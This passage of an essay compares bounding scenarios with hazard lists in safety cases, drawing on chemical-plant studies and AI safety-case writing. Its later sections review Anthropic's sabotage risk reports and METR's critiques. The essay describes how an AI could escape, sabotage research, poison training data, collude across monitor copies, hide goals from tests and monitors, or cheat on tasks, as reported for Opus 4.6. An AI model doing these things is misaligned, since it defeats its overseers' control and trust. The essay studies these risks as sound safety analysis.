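| Rupture of a truck's tank | 3,133 | 320 m | 2,200 m |
| Failure of the truck unloading arm | 14,000 | 200 m | 680 m |

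The lethal distance is how far the gas travels before its concentration falls to 6,200 parts per million, a level that would kill about 1% of people exposed for half an hour. The estimates assume a light wind and stable air.

The four largest disagreements about frequency all involve ships or trucks. For the truck's tank, the common assumptions widened the overall gap between estimates from a factor of about 150 to more than 3,000, with one team raising its estimate more than 600-fold.

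One team divided the failure of the truck unloading arm into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves by accident, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. General failure data existed only for the first, so the team had to guess the rates for the other three. Those guesses made up most of its estimate of about one failure in 480 years. The lowest estimate from any team was one failure in almost 7 million years.

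Lauridsen and colleagues call the high figure exceptionally pessimistic. It may be, possibly because people give a danger more weight when they see it in pieces, as the car experiment suggests. But drivers do sometimes pull away with a hose attached, and a team that uses only the available data for a broken arm may leave that out. Without a record of failures at similar plants, we cannot tell whether the detailed list exaggerated the risk or the shorter lists missed most of it.

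The teams also differed in their understanding of the physics. When liquid ammonia spills onto water, some dissolves and some evaporates. The teams put the share that evaporates at between 8% and 60%, which helps explain why their estimates of the lethal distance for the ship's tank ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

A bounding scenario can also fail before any calculation, because people may interpret it as different accidents. All the teams analysed a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank. Some took this to mean that the tank vanished and released its entire contents into the air at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the outer concrete wall held the liquid, so that ammonia escaped only by evaporating through a damaged roof. One team assumed that 40% of the roof failed. These accidents require quite different protections, but a reader who saw only the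 scenario's name would think that every team had covered the worst case.

Lauridsen and colleagues rated the sources of uncertainty from one to five stars, and only the definition of the scenario got five. Differences in the qualitative analysis, which includes listing hazards, got two. AI scenarios can be ambiguous too. "The model leaks confidential data" could mean one paragraph or an entire archive, leaked in a minute or over several months. A bounding scenario needs to state the amount, the speed, the system's access and which controls have already failed, or the reviewer can't tell what it covers.

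### Which accident comes first

The six teams that estimated probabilities initially produced similar rankings, though they disagreed about frequency. All six put the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely accidents, and four put the failure of the ship unloading arm among the most likely.

INERIS got almost the opposite result. It classified accidents by how many independent failures were needed to cause them, from one failure (the most likely class) to more than three (the least likely). On this scale, the accident involving the truck's tank was among the most likely, and the one involving the ship unloading arm was among the least likely.

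Lauridsen and colleagues explain that counting barriers ignores how strong they are. One barrier that fails once in a million attempts gives more protection than three independent barriers that each fail once in ten, which together fail once in a thousand. A developer that ranks AI scenarios by how many safeguards would have to fail could make the same mistake and pick the wrong scenarios to represent the rest.

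But a probability estimate is only useful if the failure rates behind it are reasonable. After the team that raised its estimate for the truck's tank 600-fold did so, the tank was no longer among its least likely accidents. In an early European exercise on system reliability, each team gave an error range for its estimates, but these ranges were much narrower than the differences between teams, so the analysts were overconfident.

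### Worst cases or many cases

The ASSURANCE project also includes a comparison close to one between bounding and enumeration. European planners use risk analyses to decide how close to a chemical plant people may build. France based this decision on the consequences of selected severe accidents, while the Netherlands added up the risk from a large number of accidents and drew the boundary where a person's yearly chance of death fell to a set level.

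The teams' estimates of the lethal distance for the rupture of a pressurised tank ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. When five teams added up the risks from all their accidents, their estimates of the distance at which the yearly risk of death fell to one in a million ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres. These agreed much better, possibly because errors about separate accidents partly cancelled out. But for the planners' limit of one in 100,000, the estimates ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres, so adding up many accidents did not reliably make the teams agree.

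Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that differences between analysts can affect the decision more than the choice between these two kinds of method. This fits the rest of their evidence and suggests that a regulator might gain more from commissioning a second team than from prescribing a method. But seven teams could agree exactly on a safety distance and still all have overlooked the same accident. Nobody knew the true list of hazards at the ammonia store, so the project could measure how much the teams disagreed but not how many hazards they missed.

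### Google's pilot and the use of language models

A pilot at Google provides some evidence about how well STPA finds hazards. Two engineers worked part-time for five months, using STPA to analyse the reliability of a service. Mylius reports their conclusion that finding the defects through an analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

If the claim is right, this is a good return. Two people working half-time for five months would equal five months of one engineer's work, and a single major incident at a large company can easily cost more than that. The pilot also involved experienced staff and a real system with real defects.

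But there was no comparison group. Two capable engineers who spent five months studying the service with FMEA, or with no formal method, might have found the same defects. The claim about prevention is also a judgement about what would have happened. Someone would have had to find the defect in advance, recognise its importance and get it fixed, and the Nimrod case shows that the last step can easily fail. Engineers who know about past incidents may also find it easier to see the defects that led to them.

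Mylius suggests that a systematic method would let large language models do more of the analysis, reducing the work for human experts. STPA looks well suited to this. A model can check what would happen if each command in a control diagram came too late, a repetitive task that can bore human analysts. It could also be a cheap second team, producing its own list before the human analysts share theirs.

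Such a list would need a careful test against human experts. A count of plausible entries would favour the model, since it can produce hundreds. The test should instead measure how many known hazards on a hidden list the model finds, and how much time experts spend rejecting wrong or trivial entries. The hidden list should not come from famous accidents, which may be in the model's training data. The developer shouldn't use the same model to write the safety case and to check it, since it may miss the same hazards both times.

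### A trial of bounding against enumeration

None of these studies randomly assigned teams to use either bounding scenarios or a hazard list in a safety case and then compared how many dangers each approach left unaddressed. The car experiment used a simple, familiar machine. ASSURANCE had only seven teams, and they differed in nationality, experience and software as well as in method. Google's pilot had one team. None of these studies shows that one approach finds more hazards in frontier AI.

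To run a direct trial, organisers could build a realistic AI agent that handles software requests inside a closed copy of a company's network, and prepare a secret set of 20 failure modes. Some would come from unpublished incidents and others from specialists who had studied the agent for months. The set should include small and catastrophic failures, combinations of failures, and at least a few failures that arise only when a team adds a common control, such as a central store for logs.

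Teams of three would receive the same documents, hours and budget for controls, and the organisers would randomly assign each team to one of three groups. The first group would choose a few bounding scenarios and derive controls from them, the second would list failure modes and address each one, and the third would follow the nuclear practice of making a list and then grouping its entries. Separate testers who didn't know which method a team had used would then test its controls against the 20 failures.

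The main result should be how many failures each team's controls stop, rather than how many the team listed. The main advantage of bounding is supposed to be that it stops hazards the team never listed, so counting listed hazards would penalise bounding teams. The organisers would also have to check that the agent could still do its ordinary work, because otherwise a team could win by disconnecting it.

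The trial would need more people than most safety experiments use. Suppose teams using one method stop an average of 12 of the 20 failures and teams using another stop 10, with a standard deviation of 3 within each group. The organisers would need about 36 teams per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Three groups would require 108 teams, or 324 people. If the true difference were four failures, about ten teams per group would be enough. An experiment with seven teams could detect only a very large effect.

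Students would cost less to recruit than professionals, but experience reduced the error in the car experiment and might help one method more than the other. Someone who has watched many AI agents fail may choose good bounding scenarios from memory, while a beginner may depend on the prompts in a table. The organisers could recruit both students and professionals and check whether the ranking of the methods differs between the two groups.

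A second stage could test what happens when the system changes. The organisers would replace the agent's model with a more capable one, give the teams a day to revise their safety cases and run a new set of failures. Testers should also see each team's controls and look for ways around them, because a fixed set of 20 failures does not adapt as an attacker would. This stage might favour enumeration if its records help teams find outdated assumptions, or bounding if general controls hold up better against a new model.

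Even a good trial would have limits. The secret set could contain only failures that somebody had already thought of, so the organisers should also record any new ones that testers find. A trial that lasts a few weeks also can't reproduce four years of budget cuts and staff changes, so it would reveal little about hazards that people list but never resolve.

A much smaller study could come first. Researchers could give one group of reviewers a safety case with 12 scenarios and another group the same case with only four of them, then ask both how many of the next 100 serious incidents would fall outside those four. The two groups should give the same answer. If the second group's answer is much lower, the mistake that Fischhoff and colleagues found among mechanics also affects people who review AI systems. Researchers could then test remedies, such as printing the full list behind each bounding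 scenario or making reviewers write down their own hazards before they open the document.

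## What writers on AI safety cases propose

No trial has compared the approaches, so people who write about AI safety cases argue from worked examples or from experience in other industries. Two works from 2024 started much of the debate. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed a procedure for writing a safety case, and Buhl and colleagues asked how companies and regulators could use one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* reports that the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus on research priorities both drew on these works to define safety cases, and that none of the AI safety-case research it cites had been formally peer reviewed.

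### Starting from outcomes that must not happen

Clymer and colleagues model their six steps on traditional methods such as FMEA. The developer first describes what it wants to release and where, including the AI models, the other software and the people who oversee them. It then replaces the vague claim that the system won't cause a catastrophe with a list of specific outcomes that must not happen, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leaving the company's servers. Next, it justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as that outside hackers can't steal the weights without help from the AI. It then divides the system into subsystems, such as one AI agent and the program that monitors it. In the last two steps, the developer examines how a subsystem could cause a listed outcome alone, and how several could cause it together.

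This method combines enumeration with a worst-case assumption. For each subsystem, the developer can argue that the AI is unable to cause the outcome, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the AI reliably behaves well. For much more advanced systems, the developer could also rely on the judgement of trustworthy AI advisers. When the argument depends on safeguards, Clymer and colleagues assume that some models and users will pursue the most effective strategy available to them. The developer therefore has to list outcomes but not motives, which is the main advantage of bounding for AI.

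Red-teamers still have to find those strategies, and Clymer and colleagues accept that red-teamers will probably miss some. The developer must instead argue that its red-teamers are about as good at finding strategies as the users and AI systems they stand in for. That standard is reasonable for a weak model, but it would be very hard to meet for a model that is better at hacking than its testers.

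The final step, on subsystems acting together, can change the result enormously. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent. Each attempt to escape has a 1% chance of success and a 90% chance of being caught, and otherwise fails unnoticed. If the copies try one at a time, and the company shuts them all down as soon as it catches one, Clymer and colleagues give a formula for the chance that an attempt succeeds first:

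> P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)] = 0.01 / (0.90 + 0.01) ≈ 1.1%

If all 1,000 copies try to escape at the same moment, the shutdown comes too late. If each has a 1% chance of escaping and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. A safety case that covers only single agents would miss this, even if its failure rates were all correct.

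Attempts may not be independent, because an agent that fails unnoticed could learn about the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues suggest giving test systems some practice attempts before measuring how often they succeed. They also describe other collective strategies, such as AI systems threatening to stop running a power grid, and say their list isn't comprehensive.

Clymer and colleagues recommend that independent experts look for omissions by writing a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, so that a regulator can hear both sides. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. Neither point shows that the combination would fail for AI. Ord and colleagues advise something very similar, which is to have a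 second team argue that the danger is real. The bigger problem may be money, because Clymer and colleagues want at least as much expert effort to go into the risk case as into the safety case. They suggest that regulators pay for it.

### How much one safety case can cover

Buhl and colleagues think nobody can assess every scenario for a general-purpose system, so they consider several ways to narrow the assessment. A developer could write separate safety cases for particular applications instead of one for general release. It could also limit a case's objectives to a few areas of risk, or measure something related to risk, such as whether the model has crossed a capability threshold.

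Narrowing the scope of a safety case makes it easier to finish by leaving something out. That can be legitimate if something in the real world enforces the boundary. For example, Buhl and colleagues note that a developer that excludes medical diagnosis from its safety case may have to explain how it will prevent people from using the system for diagnosis. Without such a control, patients remain exposed to a hazard that the safety case doesn't address.

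Thresholds need a similar justification. According to Buhl and colleagues, a developer must show that it followed its own safety policy and explain why a system below the policy's thresholds is safe enough to release. They leave open how to deal with risks that depend less on dangerous capabilities, such as malfunctions. A model that can't provide any information about weapons could still recommend the same wrong dose to thousands of hospitals, and a list of dangerous capabilities wouldn't include this hazard.

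For the near future, Buhl and colleagues therefore propose enumeration over a deliberately short list of risk areas. They don't claim that these areas represent the others, so the coverage condition doesn't apply. But a reader who sees a top claim of "no unacceptable risk" may assume more than the list supports.

### The charge that hazard analysis is inconsistent and late

Researchers in traditional safety engineering have been more critical. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York, argues that the AI literature uses the term "safety case" but leaves out most of the method. In their view, this undermines the whole idea, because the main reason to expect safety cases to work for AI is that they have been useful in other fields.

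The first criticism is that it's unclear what counts as a hazard. For example, an AI system pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend could always be a hazard, or only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues suggested thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage as an example of a catastrophe, while Buhl and colleagues suggested tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. An accident that killed 3,000 people would be a catastrophe under the first definition but not the second.

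The order of work matters more than the exact severity limit. A traditional analyst identifies a hazard first and then assesses its severity. If she starts by excluding everything below the limit, she loses the record of small failures that could become large ones. Suppose an agent deletes a few files it was told to keep, and nobody lists the failure because the damage is trivial. A year later, the company gives the same agent access to its customers' databases, and the safety case contains nothing to remind anyone to check whether it still deletes files.

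The second charge is that AI developers begin too late. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of the decisions they made throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash in tests. Timing also affects which controls are available. A developer that identifies help with biological weapons as a hazard before training can leave dangerous material out of the training data. If it waits until the model is finished, it has to rely more on teaching the model to refuse and on filtering its answers.

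The charge fits Clymer and colleagues fairly well, since they concentrate on deployment decisions and mention only briefly that a developer could adapt their framework to training. It is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who want developers to sketch the argument during development and use the sketch to find gaps and choose safeguards. They also want the developer to update the case after release, for instance when someone finds a new way around the model's safeguards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* acknowledges that they discuss this, though briefly.

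The paper also recommends a hazard log, which records each hazard and can be linked to a system that assigns someone to deal with it. This is meant to keep hazards from being listed and then left unresolved, as they were on the Nimrod. Another example is a model that might help with chemical or biological weapons. The developer can't remove all the relevant training data, so it trains the model on people's ratings of its answers. This training can also make the model more inclined to flatter its users, so the record includes that risk too, and a named person must decide whether to accept it.

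### Two hazardous events out of many

The same authors then build their own safety case, whose top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They support this claim by addressing two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, where a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, and the capability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, their argument relies on controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

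This largely answers their own complaint about timing, but not their complaint about identifying hazards. They describe the two events as two of many, but give no method for choosing them and no reason why controlling these two would control the rest. Suppose a model openly and obediently helps a criminal shut down a power grid. The model hasn't deceived anyone and no weapon of the listed kinds is involved, so both supporting claims could be true while the top claim is false. The argument therefore has a gap under Bloomfield and Rushby's rule that the parts must add up to the whole.

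Even the labels are uncertain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm. A capability and a hidden aim look more like sources than events, but the paper calls deceptive alignment both a hazard and a hazardous event. If specialists who criticise inconsistent terms find it hard to apply their own, the difficulty probably comes partly from the subject.

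This safety case is presented as an illustration of how to connect controls to claims, so it would be unfair to judge it as a finished one. But it fits neither approach, because two entries are too few for enumeration and nobody has argued that they bound the others. The easiest repair would be to limit the top claim to the two events. A more ambitious repair would be to publish the longer list they came from and show what happened to every other entry.

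### STPA applied to an AI research agent

Mylius found that AI companies' published safety frameworks lacked systematic analysis, and he tried to supply it. He took a scenario from a sketch of an AI safety case. In the scenario, a company uses an AI agent for its own research. The agent can read and change confidential code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. Two AI monitors and a human reviewer check its work. One monitor is a weaker model that the company trusts, and the other is a second copy of the agent, which might cooperate with the copy it monitors.

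He listed six losses that the company would want to avoid, including damage to its reputation, and chose the loss of confidential material. Of the 18 hazards in his threat model, he pursued one in which the agent sends sensitive data outside the company. After drawing a diagram of who controls what, he looked for ways each command could be unsafe. He presented 15 such unsafe control actions for four of the commands and examined four in detail, including one in which staff are too slow to shut the agent down.

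Some of the causes Mylius found were technical, such as a software fault and a missing check that a command had worked. Others were human or organisational. For example, security staff might lack the authority to insist on a shutdown when managers want the research finished. An analyst who considered only what the AI could do might well overlook this. Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss.

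His tables link the late shutdown to 12 of the 18 hazards, and the four unsafe actions together to 13. A developer could use such links to look for bounding scenarios, because it makes sense to demand high performance from a command that matters for 12 hazards. But the links don't prove that one requirement would cover every linked hazard. A shutdown within ten minutes might stop one kind of theft and be far too slow for another. Other parts of the analysis would need to address the five hazards that have no link to these four actions.

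Mylius demonstrates STPA clearly, but the evidence that it finds more than other methods is much weaker. He did the analysis alone, with comments from reviewers. No second analyst spent the same number of hours using another method, and he acknowledges that other systematic methods might reach similar results. He compared his results with a sketch that was not meant to be exhaustive, so it was fairly easy to find something it lacked. Within an hour, a group of experienced managers might have thought of the pressure to delay a shutdown.

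He also took the hazard list as given. His analysis could therefore find new causes of data theft, but it wasn't designed to find a 19th hazard. It left out the company's pre-deployment testing, so any error in those tests would be outside its scope. The demonstration supports STPA more as a way to explore a hazard someone has already chosen than as a way to choose hazards.

Mylius seems comfortable with this, since he advises companies to start with the hazards they fear most. The company chooses the severe hazards first and then lists their causes, which reverses the order used in nuclear safety. Any hazard it overlooks at the start never gets the detailed analysis.

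He recommends a pilot in which one or two people apply STPA to a real system and compare the results with those of the company's current methods. They would record the cost, the new loss scenarios and the severity of the losses. This would be much more informative than another paper exercise, especially if the company wrote down its existing list before the pilot began.

### Reasoning back from one disaster

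Both STPA and the list of unacceptable outcomes work backwards from harm. A *pre-mortem* does this with a single story. Participants assume that a plan has already failed and work out how it happened.

Working backwards from an imagined disaster can reveal gaps between organisations that a safety case written by one company could easily overlook. For example, officials might imagine that terrorists have attacked a city's railway with help from a chatbot. They might decide that the chatbot's filter missed some of the requests, and that a monitoring program flagged others but the employee who read the warning didn't know whether she could tell the police. They might also decide that the police had no contact at the company and that the railway had never practised for such an attack.

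How widely the lesson applies depends on what the officials do next. A filter for questions about railways would give the company little protection against an attack on a water supply, but an agreement with the police on how to report credible threats could help with many kinds of attack, including some that nobody involved imagined. So the single scenario can lead to general controls, but it can't show which other scenarios they cover. To treat it as a bounding scenario, the officials would have to test the new controls against a different attack.

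A detailed story is also easy to believe, so the participants may conclude that an attack on the railway is especially likely, even though they chose it only as an example.

### Whether aircraft and reactors are good models

Bloomfield and Rushby give the broadest argument for learning from older industries. They describe eight steps, from defining the system's environment, through hazard analysis and safety requirements, to the overall safety case. For general-purpose models, the early steps are difficult because the developer doesn't know what others will build with the model, and the later ones because nobody understands in detail how a trained model works. They criticize company frameworks for relying on weak evidence such as red-teaming and on adjusting the model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

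As a remedy, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest taking representative applications through the entire process. They also want a separate guard that monitors what the AI does and is simple enough to check thoroughly. Their proposal resembles the nuclear practice of combining a broad search with selected cases, except that the cases should be typical as well as severe. A typical case can help show whether the methods work at all, but it can't bound worse cases, and they don't claim that it can.

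The best reply is that this still requires somebody to decide which system is representative. A thorough study of an AI system that writes software would provide little evidence about the same model used as a companion for teenagers. Guards work well when a few measurements can distinguish safe states from dangerous ones, as in a reactor, but no comparable measurement would reveal the subtly wrong safety research in the earlier worked example.

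Some researchers on AI control, which studies safeguards that should hold even if an AI system tries to defeat them, go further and doubt the comparison with safety engineering. Safety engineers mostly manage complicated machines whose parts they understand. An AI deployment may have few parts, but the most important one is a model that nobody understands well, and that model or a hostile user may also work against the safeguards.

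These researchers find a closer parallel in the employee who abuses access that she needs for her job. Like an employer, the developer decides what the AI may access and can watch what it does. One important difference is that if every agent is a copy of the same model, they could all have the same bad aim, and having a random copy check an agent's work would then offer no protection. In a company, asking a random colleague to check someone's work is a sensible precaution because it is very unlikely that 90% of the staff are spies.

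This objection is a bigger problem for hazard lists than for bounding scenarios. If failures happen by chance, a list that covers 95% of them removes most of the risk, but an attacker who can find the other 5% will use it every time. Assuming worst-case behaviour works better, provided the testers are skilled enough.

Nuclear safety also deals with intelligent enemies. American nuclear plants must be able to resist a defined attacking force, which may be well trained, enter at several points and have help from an insider. Inspectors stage mock attacks to test the guards. The defined force is a bounding scenario for attackers, the "design basis threat" that Bloomfield and Rushby describe. This approach works partly because governments know a good deal about what armed groups can do. Developers know much less about what their next model can do, so they would find it harder to set and justify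 such a limit.

The second reply is that if developers can't yet rule out hostile behaviour, they lack knowledge that research might provide. On this view, the comparison with aircraft remains useful because it shows how far AI is from the confidence people expect of other dangerous technology. This reply defends the standard, but it doesn't show that developers can meet it with the engineers' tools. Even *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which recommends those tools to AI developers, says that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, and cites practical difficulties in moving from one to the other.

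### Putting a number on what nobody listed

All these proposals leave some risk outside the list. In an essay for MIRI that gives their own views, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that developers should estimate this risk too. They compare AI development to walking through a minefield, where people can avoid the mines they detect and build better detectors, but also have to allow for mines their detectors can't find. Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' safety frameworks as they stood in early 2025 and found that most made some attempt to avoid the hazards they could detect, but almost none to allow for those they couldn't.

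They want a developer to estimate the total risk to society, including the chance that it has failed to anticipate a dangerous capability, and to stop if the risk exceeds the expected benefits. Otherwise, the developer implicitly counts any risk missing from the framework as zero. Ord and colleagues' formula reveals the same mistake in claims of very low risk.

Nobody has good data for such an estimate. If one developer puts the unlisted risk at 0.1% and another at 10%, their test results may not show which of them is closer. MIRI's writers answer that even a guess is useful once it is public, because others can criticise it and the developer can revise it. They are right that publishing a guess is better than assuming without saying so that the risk is zero. A developer could make its guess easier to check by also predicting how many of next year's minor incidents will fall outside its hazard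 list. A poor record on these predictions would be a clear warning about its estimate for catastrophes, although a good record wouldn't prove that estimate right.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* suggests applying a principle from British safety law to AI, where even a tiny chance of human extinction would otherwise seem to outweigh everything else. The principle is that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a company keeps adding protections until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. As Buhl and colleagues describe the common practice, the principle applies only to a middle range of risk, and a company must not exceed the top of that range. The company therefore still needs at least a rough estimate of its total risk to know whether it is below that limit.

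Bloomfield and Rushby take a more practical approach to unlisted hazards and propose preparing to recover from them. They distinguish resilience to the events a system was designed for from resilience to all other events, including threats that people knew about but dismissed. A company that can quickly disconnect an AI system and restore clean copies of its data is better prepared for many kinds of failure, whether or not anyone predicted them. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that resilience to events outside the design is much harder to achieve, and that the extra resources and connections it needs can make a system worse at handling the events its designers did expect. They also name some losses from which nobody can recover, including the loss of secret information, which is the hazard Mylius chose to analyse.

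## What developers' risk reports cover, and what outside reviewers found

In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) published an argument of this kind about Claude Opus 4, which was already in use. The *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* covers this model because it was the company's most capable when drafting began. The pilot was practice for a requirement in Anthropic's safety policy, which will apply to sufficiently capable future models. For those models, the company must identify in writing the most relevant risks from misaligned goals and explain how it has reduced them. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) call the pilot a risk report because it describes the existing level of risk. The term "safety case" might imply an argument that the risk meets a level set in advance.

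### Three general claims and nine pathways

Anthropic uses "sabotage risk" to mean the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developer's intentions, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. This excludes a terrorist using Claude to plan an attack, as well as lesser faults such as flattering users.

Anthropic begins with three general claims about Opus 4. The model is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work. It can't reliably hide its reasoning or evidence of its actions on complex tasks, even when told to. And it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across conversations, although it may misbehave in rare, isolated cases.

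These general claims give some protection against plots that nobody has described. An unskilled model would probably bungle a long plot, and Anthropic expects that it would restrict or modify the model after a handful of clearly detected attempts. A plot made up of thousands of small acts in separate conversations requires the model to have the same goal in all of them. But a single, simple act requires neither skill nor a lasting goal, so the claims do much less to rule it out.

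Anthropic therefore also analyses nine pathways individually. It rates each by how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest step would be, and then rates the protections:

| Pathway | Frequency | Difficulty | Protection from lack of harmful goals | Protection from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor work throughout safety research | High | Low | Strong | Weak |
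| A few well-chosen acts of sabotage in safety research | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hidden weaknesses in code for later models to exploit | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoned training data for later models | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Leaks of the company's secrets | Low | Low | Moderate | Weak |
| Escape to an outside server | Low | High | Moderate | Strong |
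| An unmonitored copy running inside Anthropic | Moderate | High | Moderate | Weak |
| Research sabotage at another AI developer | Varied | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Slanted information for decision-makers in a major government | High | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |

Of the nine pathways, only the leak pathway is rated low on both frequency and difficulty, and Anthropic considers it the least well protected and the most likely to lead to a significant incident. The company ran Opus 4 ten times in each of 11 simulated situations where the model found evidence of severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI developer, and it leaked nothing. Even if all 110 runs were independent, this result would rule out only leak rates above about 2.7% with 95% confidence, and ten runs of the same situation provide less evidence than runs of ten different situations. Anthropic accepts that its methods are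 far from ruling out rare behaviour that needs only one conversation.

A leak is also the least direct pathway to a catastrophe. It makes a catastrophe more likely only if Anthropic's success as a company makes AI safer overall, which Anthropic assumes.

### What the nine pathways represent

Anthropic chose pathways it considers "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each would give fairly high assurance against sabotage risk as a whole. It expects the overwhelming majority of the risk to pass through one of these pathways or a similar one that the same protections would address.

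This is close to the coverage condition. Working with intermediate outcomes means analysts don't have to predict the final disaster. A model that escaped to an outside server might attack a bank or help build a weapon, but the controls that keep it from escaping would prevent both. The pathways serve much the same purpose as the physical barriers around a reactor core.

The weak point is the word "similar". If an outcome counts as similar whenever the same protections address it, the nine pathways cover every similar outcome by definition. Anthropic needs to show that little of the risk lies in outcomes that require other protections. A reviewer could check this against a longer list of candidate pathways, with Anthropic's reasons for merging or rejecting each one, but Anthropic introduces the nine without one. Nuclear operators must produce a comparable list before grouping faults.

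Anthropic explains why seven of the nine pathways concern its own use of the model. It expects to give its models powerful access earlier than most customers do, and a model inside the company is close to large amounts of computing power and to research that affects the future of AI. The other two pathways cover rival developers and governments. No pathway covers a power company or a hospital, though Anthropic acknowledges that customers can connect Claude to any powerful tools without telling Anthropic. An agent with access to a power company's switches might do great harm with one simple command, and Anthropic's internal monitoring wouldn't detect it.

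In a short section on other pathways, Anthropic says that it doesn't think anyone deeply understands the range of such risks. It makes what it calls a "narrower claim", that its evidence is enough to argue that any severe sabotage pathway has been "largely mitigated", and doesn't argue that its list is sufficient. The claim is narrower because it doesn't require a complete list, but it applies to every severe pathway, including those nobody has thought of. It is plausible for pathways that need long plots or constant misbehaviour, where the general claims help. The leak analysis gives reason to doubt it for an unlisted pathway that needs only one simple act, and the consequences could be worse than those of a leak.

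### When the argument expires

A grouping of scenarios can become unsound when the model improves, and Anthropic deals with this better than with unlisted pathways. It lists the claims its conclusion depends on and gives an example of what would undermine each. For instance, Anthropic would need to revisit the argument if a new model's reasoning improved by as much as three months of progress at the early-2025 pace, or if the company used a model in a setting relevant to one of the pathways where fewer than 25 technical staff had any meaningful view of its behaviour. These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but a reviewer can check them much more easily than a promise to update the case when circumstances change.

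By the time the pilot was published, Anthropic had judged that its conditions covered Claude Opus 4.1 but excluded the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which had shown signs of recognising when they were being tested. According to Bowman's (2025) talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the analysis took six months and needed information from hundreds of people. Doubling the number of pathways would probably have delayed the report further, which is a practical argument for a short list.

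### From nine pathways to eight

Anthropic prepared another sabotage risk report in February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), this report has eight pathways, which are all the earlier ones except the leak pathway. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also reviewed the pilot. Anthropic used the same eight pathways in a broader risk report that month, again followed by a section on other pathways.

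Anthropic dropped the pathway it had called the least well protected. Dropping it is defensible, because Anthropic expected a leak to contribute much less to a catastrophe than the more direct pathways would. But according to the 2025 ratings, the leak was also the only pathway that clearly tested whether the company could stop a single, simple act. Choosing scenarios by severity can therefore remove a test of the controls. Anthropic could have kept that test by replacing the leak with an equally simple but more dangerous act.

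The general claims also changed. In 2025, Anthropic's first claim was that the model was unreliable at complex work. For Opus 4.6, METR lists four claims: models trained by Anthropic's current methods are relatively unlikely to have coherent dangerous goals; tests of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of such goals; the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests; and limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under the existing safeguards.

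Anthropic's argument therefore relies more on the model's goals being harmless and less on its capabilities being limited. Harmless goals would protect against unlisted pathways as well as limited capabilities do, but they are harder to verify because a model with harmful goals would have a reason to appear harmless.

The broader report also discusses what limits the spread of complex plans and of misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts. For example, one copy of a model might leave a message that leads hundreds of other copies to misbehave. Anthropic discusses this under its protections rather than as a separate pathway, which is defensible because such a message could lead to several of the eight outcomes. But anyone who checks only the pathways, one at a time, could overlook it.

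### What METR accepted and what it disputed

METR saw an unredacted version of the pilot report and could question Anthropic's staff. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk from Opus 4 was very low. It also accepts that low risk on each of the nine pathways indicates low sabotage risk overall, and raises no issue with how Anthropic chose the pathways.

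METR raised three significant issues. First, Opus 4 might have learned to hide misaligned goals without reasoning about them in words, in which case monitors that read its reasoning would find nothing. Second, it might have learned to recognise tests in the same way. Third, Anthropic didn't explain how it had judged the difficulty of some pathways, mainly the targeted sabotage of safety research and the poisoning of training data. METR points out that current systems might be able to do these things if the company took no precautions. The difficulty ratings affect the scope of the whole argument, because two of its three general claims give reassurance only about difficult plots. If poisoning the data is easy, those two claims give little reassurance about it.

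A question from METR led Anthropic to discover a mistake that readers of the finished report could not have found. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

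In March 2026, METR again agreed with the overall conclusion, that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, and again accepted the set of pathways. But it had two major objections.

The first concern was that Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's tests as artificial and behave well only for that reason. METR had also seen misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught. While measuring the length of tasks the models could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR thought other misbehaviour, possibly more severe, might have gone unnoticed. It was therefore uncertain whether Opus 4.6 was unable to hide harmful goals, and only "mostly" agreed with Anthropic about the three pathways that depend most on the alignment assessment.

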